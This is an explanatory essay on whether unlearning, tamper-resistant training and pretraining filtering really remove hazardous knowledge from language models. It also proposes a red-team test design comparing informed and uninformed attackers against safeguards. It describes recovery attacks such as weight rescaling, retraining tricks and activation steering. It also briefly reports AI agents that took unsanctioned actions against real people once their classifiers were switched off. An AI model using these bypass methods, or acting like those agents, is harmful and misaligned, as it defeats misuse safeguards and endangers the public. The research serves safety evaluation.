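Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference exactly. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If a model has really lost the fact, its weights would have come out no differently, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after removal, this means

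**I(U(θ); Y) = 0**

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a model. The developer first collects a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of texts about everything the model should still know. Further training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set. One method, gradient difference, does this by minimising

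**loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)**

A model's loss is low when it predicts a text well, so the minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The number α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and preserves it for other text.

Finally, the developer tests the result, often on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

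A score near 25% could mean the knowledge was removed or only hidden, because the test records only which option the model picks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined a model that scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full replies. A high score can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions.

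### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can tell hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to a model to remove all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the withheld facts, so if its score on them recovered, those facts must still have been in the weights.

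Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods and calculated

**recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy ÷ original model's accuracy**

with both accuracies measured on the withheld facts after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the main stage in which it reads a huge body of text, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

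This figure slightly overstates how much came back, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model 66%, which gives a recovery rate of 88%. Calculated this way, even a model that had never known the facts would have a recovery rate of 33%, because guessing alone would earn it 25%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores leaves 41 out of 50, or 82%. The corrected rate still indicates that most of the knowledge was there.

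Deeb and Roger also checked their method on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so learning some of them helped little with guessing the others. They then deliberately hid the birthdays in a model by teaching them to the first half of its layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Its score fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

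The test is less informative when it recovers nothing. Deeb and Roger note that it could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model. Two of their three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Those methods may have actually removed the birthdays, but the result also means that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

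Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried a wider range of attacks with full access to the weights. The table shows the biology score of Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, before and after RMU.

| State of the model | Score on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% |
| After RMU | 29.9% |
| After RMU, answers read from intermediate layers | 31.8% |
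| After RMU, with an optimised prompt | 53.9% |
| After RMU, with 0.9% of the weights disabled | 54.0% |
| After RMU, retrained on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% |
| After RMU, with internal activity altered as it runs | 64.7% |

A model can't learn much about dangerous pathogens from ten texts outside the hazardous material, so nearly all the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already. But a tester who had only read answers from the intermediate layers would have found almost none of it and might have concluded that unlearning had worked.

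Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr to refuse hazardous questions. The same small amount of retraining brought that model back to 57.0%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. However, RMU's developers had designed it for attackers with only black-box access.

Both studies date from 2024 and tested methods on finished models trained on the dangerous text. Since then, researchers have put more effort into training safeguards to survive retraining and into stopping models from learning the material at all.

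### Safeguards trained to survive retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called TAR. The developer starts with an unlearned model and simulates an attacker who retrains it on hazardous text for several steps, each of which is one update to the weights. The developer then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text. The developer repeats this cycle hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

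TAR's developers assumed an attacker who could run, for example, 500 steps of retraining but couldn't use a significant fraction of the resources that the original training required. They didn't consider jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of retraining, but the current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests against up to 26 attacks.

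The model that did better in the chat format was an early TAR model. Qi and colleagues also reran three of the original attacks on a newer version, five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the training texts. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly worked. In the reruns, each attack's best result was over 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

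Qi and colleagues then found why some attacks had failed. TAR made the first few updates so large that they seemed to damage the model, and starting the retraining more gently avoided this. An attacker with the weights can discover such a mechanism by watching a training run, even if the developer never describes it. Retraining on the harmless retain set also largely restored the biology score, which suggests that TAR had left much of the knowledge in place. The safeguard also made the model much worse at school mathematics. The newer TAR model scored 4.8% on one test, compared with 74.4% before.

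Like Carlini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues want developers to state which attacks a safeguard should survive. They compare this with the rating of burglary safes, where "TL-15" means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Attackers may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a similar safeguard, SEAM, against two attacks that involve no retraining. The attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. A new defence in the same paper reduced those rates, but no defence it tested stopped the attacks completely. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for ICML, calls resistance to retraining an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

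### Leaving the text out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version let a classifier keep some of the flagged documents in a final stage. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

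The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

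The attack was large by the standards of earlier research, but it took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The result is good evidence that filtering resists an attack that uses little compute, but it doesn't show what an attacker with a hundred times as much compute could do.

Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit-breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, made this harder. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

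O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. But a more capable model might help someone combine and apply material they couldn't use on their own. The same weakness could be useful in a closed system, where a company could give a filtered model a database of sensitive biology and open it only to vetted users.

### A challenge to the filtering results

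In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) returned to the published *Deep Ignorance* models and used the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers. If a model multiplies two numbers, doubling one and halving the other leaves its answers unchanged but can change how quickly retraining alters them. An attacker can rescale the weights this way without extra data or training.

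Rosati and colleagues retrained each model for 293 steps on biology questions from WMDP and averaged three runs. The last column shows accuracy on questions kept out of the retraining.

| Model | Questions used in retraining | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
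| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was simply an artefact of how the weights were scaled. On the withheld questions, rescaling reduced the unfiltered model's lead from about 15 points to 6, though the remaining difference is uncertain because there were only three runs. A fair comparison would also let the attacker look for the best rescaling of the unfiltered model. And training for 293 steps on test questions is a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

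The second row of the table is a more serious problem for anyone who measures resistance in training steps. Rescaling made the unfiltered model learn about as slowly as the filtered one without removing any knowledge from it. A developer could therefore publish a high step count for a model that still contains all the dangerous knowledge, and that count would hold only until somebody reversed the rescaling.

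Rosati and colleagues also prove that removal alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning. For example, a model with a single weight *a* might predict *a* × *x* when the right answer is always *x*. At *a* = 0, its output contains no information about the answer, so it passes a test of complete removal, yet one update can set *a* to 1 and make every answer right. Real models are far more complicated, but harmless texts about related subjects can also give them most of what they need to learn a dangerous one.

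### Measuring removal by the cost of relearning

The number of steps or tokens needed to restore a capability says little about removal unless there is something to compare it with. Deeb and Roger made this objection to relearning time in 2024. If knowledge returns after 1,000 steps, the model may have remembered it slowly or learned it quickly. The natural comparison is a model with the same design that never had the knowledge:

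**relearning ratio = cheapest cost of restoring the capability ÷ cheapest cost of teaching it to a model that never had it**

A ratio near 0 means the knowledge was mostly hidden, while a ratio near 1 means the attacker gains almost nothing from the model's earlier training on the subject.

In this invented example, four models each score about 26% on a hazardous-knowledge test, and an attacker wants to raise their scores to 60%.

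| Model | Tokens needed with a standard method | Tokens needed with the best method found | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 250 million | 200 million | 1 |
| Unlearned after training | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.0025 |
| Imperfectly filtered | 180 million | 150 million | 0.75 |
| Trained to resist retraining | 300 million | 2 million | 0.01 |

With the standard method, the model trained to resist retraining looks safest because it takes longer to retrain than the model that was never taught the dangerous knowledge. But the best method shows that the resistant model still contains nearly all of that knowledge. The imperfectly filtered model has lost most of the knowledge, although its ratio of 0.75 doesn't mean that exactly three quarters of the facts are gone, because models don't learn at a constant rate.

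The choice of training text also matters. No amount of general biology text would teach a model the specific facts in the forget set. So when ten unrelated texts restored the score in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the ratio was effectively zero, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden.

Rosati and colleagues tested a very small model whose results show how the ratio of relearning time to first-time learning time can mislead. A version that had never learned the task needed about 75 steps to learn it, while versions that had learned and then unlearned it needed about 252, or about 3.4 times as many. A model can't lose more than everything it knew, so unlearning must have also made these versions harder to train. Rescaling one of them cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25, a third of the time the never-taught model took. That comparison isn't quite fair,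 because the never-taught model didn't get the same rescaling and was worse at other tasks.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added an obstacle of this kind during pretraining. They filtered out medical text, which stood in for a dangerous subject, and at regular intervals trained the model to predict some of the removed text badly. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

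| Safeguard on a model with 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

If the filtered model counts as never taught, suppression gives a relearning ratio of about 20. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 in the smallest model (113 million parameters). Glarou and Jaggi searched for the best learning rate and schedule against each model, which makes this a stronger test than one fixed attack. But much of the added relearning effort presumably comes from an obstacle, so the obvious next test is an attack that also rescales the weights.

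An attacker still needs very little text. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the data used to train the model, and the filtered model needed about as much text as a short novel. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on roughly 3,000 times as much, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, long before it can answer hard questions about biology.

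Researchers also need to know how well the model would have done without the safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that retraining Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, but that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes with different levels of filtering to measure how hard it is to restore the lost ability.

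Even a ratio of 1 doesn't make a model safe to publish. If teaching the subject to a model that never had it costs $500, complete removal protects only against people who can't spend $500 or can't find the training text. A developer deciding whether to release the weights needs to know this cost as well as the ratio.

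## A test design that separates robustness from secrecy

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, so its safeguards have almost no knowledge gap to measure. The safeguards around a hosted model can have a large gap. Measuring it requires a test that changes what attackers know and keeps everything else the same. The comparison of attacks on MELON by an attacker who had its paper and one who didn't came close, but the two may have had different query limits.

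Published guidance already covers parts of such a test. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind, and describe the safeguards they plan to use. They then collect evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The full paper, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template.

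*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes a hypothetical developer who estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate in a model of the risk that the AI assistant poses. But such an estimate holds only for attackers who know about as much as the testers did. The procedure below therefore measures success and effort at several levels of knowledge.

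| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| State which harms the safeguard must prevent, by which attackers, and what success rate is tolerable | AISI, except for the numerical limit, which is new here |
| List every secret the safeguard relies on and how quickly the developer could replace it | New here, based on the distinction between key and mechanism |
| Give matched teams increasing knowledge, with equal budgets and feedback | New here |
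| Measure the success rate and the time to the first break | Clymer and colleagues estimate effort; comparing it between teams is new here |
| Switch off components one at a time | AISI lists tests of single components as one kind of evidence |
| Replace a secret after a successful attack, then rerun the attack | New here |
| Replay successful attacks on the public product | New here |
| Repeat the test after updates and leaks | AISI recommends regular reassessment; treating a leak as a trigger is new here |

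### Listing the secrets

For each secret, the list should record who knows it, how an outsider might learn it, and how long it would take to replace. AISI sorts safeguards into model-level measures such as safety training, system-level measures such as real-time monitors, access safeguards, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. These categories are a useful checklist because a developer could easily forget maintenance. For example, an attacker who learns that a company reviews new jailbreaks only on Mondays can time an attack to begin just after a review.

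Some secrets are harder to replace than others. A company can rewrite a hidden prompt in minutes, but an exception in its content policy may have to stay. If a classifier allows questions about treating nerve agent poisoning because hospitals need the answers, the company can't drop that exception just because attackers have learned about it.

### Teams that differ only in what they know

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside testers. The paper is mainly about what a model can do at its most dangerous, but the levels also cover safeguards.

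| Level | Access to the system | Information about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's chain of thought, a version without refusal training, and a switch for the classifiers | A list of safeguards, the design of the filters and refusal logic, and performance figures |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | The same as AL1 |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and the classifiers themselves | Also thresholds, safety training data and rules for staff access |

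These levels suit an auditor who wants to find as many problems as possible, but they are less suitable for measuring a knowledge gap because each combines several kinds of help. Going from AL1 to AL2 gives testers more feedback but no new information about the safeguards. AL1 testers also know how the filters are built, although Charnock and colleagues describe the level as "minimal information". Comparing AL1 with AL3 would therefore miss whatever an attacker gains from learning the basic design.

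A better comparison gives the first team only publicly available information. A second team also gets the design and the content policy, a third gets all of that plus the thresholds and training data, and a fourth gets the weights as well. Every team gets the same feedback, such as whether each request passed. A developer who wants to know how much protection comes from hiding its classifier scores can add a team that sees live scores but no documents.

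A private copy of the classifier would give the team with the weights unlimited practice. To prevent this, the developer can keep the copy on its own servers and count each practice query towards the same limit that applies to the other teams. A thief with the weights would have no such limit, so this test understates what a thief could do. The developer should also run a version with unlimited practice and report the results separately.

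Informed testers also need time to read. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is less useful in a short evaluation because testers can't use it. If reading counts towards the time limit, the informed team might do worse simply because it spent two days reading documents. The developer should start timing after the reading and publish how long the reading took.

Testers also can't forget a design once they have read it, so anyone tested both ways must attack without inside knowledge first, and practice would also improve their second result. One solution is to have everyone attack without inside knowledge for a week. The developer then gives the documents to a randomly chosen half, and both halves continue for a second week. The gap is the difference between the halves' results in the second week, and the first week's results show whether they started out equally skilled.

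Automated attackers avoid this problem because each run can start with no memory of the last. But a language model's training data may describe a published defence, so an "uninformed" automated attacker may have more information than the tester thinks.

### A worked example

Suppose ten testers have no inside knowledge and ten others know the whole mechanism. Each tester makes 20 attempts. In each attempt, the tester has up to two hours and 50 queries to get the system to comply with one harmful request. The uninformed team succeeds in 4 of its 200 attempts and the informed team in 60 of 200.

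**Measured gap = 60/200 − 4/200 = 30% − 2% = 28 percentage points**

The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between repeated tests, is

**√(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.034**

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 21 to 35 points.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may well not be. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak will succeed on nearly every request that follows. In the extreme case, the informed team's 60 successes all came from three testers who each found one and used it on all 20 requests, while the other seven had no successes. If three of the 20 testers were going to find a universal jailbreak regardless of what they knew, all three would end up in the informed team about 10% of the time. The evidence that looked overwhelming when the 400 attempts were treated as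 independent would then be fairly weak, because the sample is really 20 people.

A more typical case lies in between. If each tester makes *m* attempts and *ρ* measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 to 1, then *n* attempts are worth about

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent ones. With 20 attempts each and *ρ* = 0.2, each team's 200 attempts are worth about 42, and the interval widens to between 13 and 43 points. It is therefore better to recruit more testers and have each make fewer attempts. AISI has published a statistical framework called HiBayES for data with this kind of nested structure.

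The time to the first break adds information that success rates don't capture. Suppose half the informed testers succeed within 9 hours, while only two uninformed testers succeed in their 40 hours. The developer can report a median of about 9 hours for the informed team and "over 40 hours" for the uninformed one. Averaging only the testers who succeeded would make the uninformed team look much faster than it was.

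The results from the teams with partial knowledge show which information accounts for the gap. If the team that knows only the design and policy succeeds in 50 of 200 attempts, then 23 of the 28 points come from knowing what is in documents that many employees have probably read. If it succeeds in only 8, nearly all the gap comes from knowing the thresholds, training data or weights, which far fewer people need to see.

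### What the results mean

| Uninformed team | Informed team | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Supports robustness at the tested budget, like Granite |
| Low | High | Shows dependence on secrecy, like Curtain |
| High | High | Shows a weak safeguard, like Paper |
| High | Low | The informed attack was badly done |

The developer has to decide what success rate counts as low before the test starts, since they could otherwise set the limit just above the result. The top of the 95% interval should also fall below the limit. For 4 successes in 200 attempts, that interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so a developer with a limit of 3% can't yet claim that uninformed attackers stay below it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note that safety papers rarely report this kind of uncertainty. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts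 are consistent with a true rate from 42% to 58%.

If the limit is, say, 10%, the worked example shows that the safeguard depends on secrecy. It still stops informed attackers 70% of the time, but the developer can't claim that it would stay within the limit after a leak.

When both rates are low, the developer should check that the informed team made good use of what it knew. One way is to plant a flaw in a test copy and describe it somewhere in the documents. If the team doesn't find the planted flaw, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that the safeguard is robust. The developer should also look for the warning signs of a weak attack.

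If the uninformed team succeeds more often than the informed team, the safeguard itself can't be the reason, because informed attackers can ignore what they know. A small difference, such as 12% for the uninformed team and 9% for the informed team, may be chance. If the difference is large, the developer should treat the higher rate as a lower bound on the success rate of informed attackers too, then find out what went wrong. The informed team may have spent all its time on a clever method that failed, while the other team tried simple ones.

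### Finding out which secret matters

Switching off components shows which layers provide the protection. Suppose informed attackers succeed 30% of the time against the full system, 32% with the input classifier off and 80% with the output classifier off. The output classifier then provides most of the protection. If uninformed attackers succeed 2% of the time against the full system and 75% with the output classifier off, switching it off shrinks the gap between the two teams from 28 points to 5. This suggests that most of the informed team's advantage came from knowing about the output classifier, so its details are the most important to keep secret.

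Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to run this test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for the ability to turn safeguards off and on, and for a version of the model without refusal training. Testers also have to attack the whole system, because multiplying the miss rates of its components may not give the miss rate of the whole. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% of attacks if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

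Disabling safeguards can be dangerous when the model can act on its own. In one cybersecurity evaluation, AISI deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access. AI agents then took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Tests that disable safeguard components should run on an isolated network unless internet access is essential.

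After a successful attack, the developer replaces one secret, then tests whether the old attacks still work and whether a team that knows the design, but not the new secret, can find new ones with the same budget. In the example, the informed team had 60 successful attacks.

| Old attacks that still work | Success rate of the new search | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 60 | 29% | Replacing the secret hardly helps, so a leak does lasting damage |
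| 5 of 60 | 29% | Replacement stops the old attacks, but informed attackers soon find others |
| 5 of 60 | 3% | The secret works as a key |

Only the last result would justify publishing everything except the secret. The same experiment could show whether MELON's hidden replacement request is a key. Testing classifier weights seems more likely to give the first or second result, because attacks often transfer between models. A developer could check this by retraining its classifier from a new random starting point and changing nothing else.

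The developer should then have someone who didn't design the attacks replay them on the public product from an ordinary account, before fixing anything.

A test result is no longer valid once the system changes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate judgement for each major deployment configuration, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings.

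After a leak, the uninformed team should be given the leaked document, even if the product hasn't changed. If that document contained everything the informed team had used, the uninformed team's success rate would rise from 2% to about 30%. A developer who had measured this gap before the leak would know how urgently to respond.

### Cost, consistency and judges

The basic comparison takes up to 800 hours of attacks. The full design, which tests attackers with four levels of knowledge against the complete system and again with each of five components turned off, would take 4,800 attempts and up to 9,600 hours. A developer could run the teams with the least and most knowledge in full and use smaller samples or automated attackers for the rest. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Every team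 should have the same stopping rule, because different rules could create a difference between their results.

Small technical differences between teams can also look like a knowledge gap. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on the same small Llama model with slightly different settings, such as the conversation template and the model's numerical precision. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable set-ups that included a system prompt. That 14-point range is half the gap in the worked example, so every team needs identical software and settings. They also warn against mixing up attacks that get one try with attacks that get many, so a success rate per query is not comparable to a rate per two-hour attempt.

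Automated judges are another source of error. Beyer and colleagues list several problems with them, including the lack of manual checks and biases towards or against particular models and attacks. Suppose a judge misses a share *a* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *b* of failures as successes, at the same rates for both teams. Then

**measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap**

If the judge had the same error rates as the one on FAR.AI's leaderboard (23.6% and 2.3%), a true gap of 28 points would appear as about 21. If informed attackers disguised their results and the judge missed half of them, the gap would appear as only 13.

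False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. The same judge would report about eight successes for the uninformed team, and more than half would be wrong. Eight transcripts are easy for people to check, so they should check every reported success from the low-scoring team, and a random sample of reported failures from both teams. AISI has published a statistical method for assessing how reliable automated judges are.

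### Leaks through testers

A developer that gives testers the whole mechanism risks causing the leak it wants to study. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British think tank RUSI with support from Google, examines this problem. One of its examples is LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody then published the model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

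Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to seven categories of security risk and one outcome, the use of a model to do harm. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, and write access to a model's internals carries the most. Test results are less sensitive overall but get a high rating for accidental exposure. That high rating makes sense for safeguard tests, because a list of working jailbreaks may be more useful to an attacker than a description of the classifier.

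Their suggested protections include logs of each session, login credentials that expire automatically, systems that don't let testers export anything, and contracts requiring testers to destroy data. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as giving testers only the information their role requires and letting them read sensitive documents on site. They also warn that people who test for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

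The test design can limit the damage from leaks. Only the best-informed team needs all the secret information, so most testers never see the weights or training data. When the test ends, the developer can replace every secret on its list that is easy to change, whether or not it suspects a leak. It should then repeat some of the attacks to check that the new version is no weaker.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. They reported in January 2026 that outside testers had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The fully informed team may therefore have to be the developer's own staff at first, with outsiders checking their work. This is a weakness, because employees might not try as hard to break their own company's safeguard.

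### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed commitments on testers' access. It explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues, who quote this wording, note that the Code doesn't say what "appropriate access" means in practice.

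Charnock and colleagues describe the Code in more detail. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories have to assess whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people can get around them, including under adversarial pressure. Where appropriate for the risk and the method, evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data and past results. For monitoring after release, outside testers should have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

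Charnock and colleagues infer from this that testers need substantial information about safeguards, and that AL1 is the minimum under the Code. Their reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. The provisions they describe don't require companies to compare informed and uninformed attackers. A company could presumably comply by using a single team and learn little about how much it depends on secrecy.

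Twenty business days would be enough for the basic comparison, in which each tester attacks for at most 40 hours. Testers have often had less time than that. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), in its entry covering GPT-5, lists the longest continuous access for an outside tester as more than two weeks and at most three.

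California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't entitle those evaluators to any particular access. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

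### What a public report should state

A developer can publish the results of this test without revealing the mechanism, because readers only need to know what kinds of information each team had. For example, the developer can safely say that the informed team had the classifier's thresholds without disclosing their values.

A developer should report the gap even when it is large, because customers and regulators need it to judge how serious a leak would be. Publishing a large gap also shows attackers that the company's documents are worth stealing, so the developer could reasonably delay the report for a few weeks to replace secrets or strengthen the safeguard.

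Results for individual components are more sensitive because they show attackers which layer to concentrate on. The developer can give these results to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential and proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify companies' claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

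The public report should state:

- the version and deployment configuration tested, the dates, and any changes to the safeguards since then
- the harms covered, the definition of a successful attack, and the success rate the developer had decided to tolerate
- how many attackers took part, their experience, and how the developer assigned them to teams
- the kinds of information each team had
- the hours, queries and feedback each team received, and whether account bans were active
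- successes and attempts for each team, the number of testers who succeeded, and the gap with its interval
- the time to the first break, including testers who never succeeded
- who or what judged the answers, and the judge's error rates
- how often the safeguard blocked harmless requests during the same period
- how many secrets the safeguard relies on, how many the developer can replace within a day, and whether replacing them stopped the attacks
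- how many successful attacks also worked from an ordinary account on the public product
- which breaks remain unfixed, described only by the kind of harm they allow
- who checked the results, what they could see, and which events will trigger the next test
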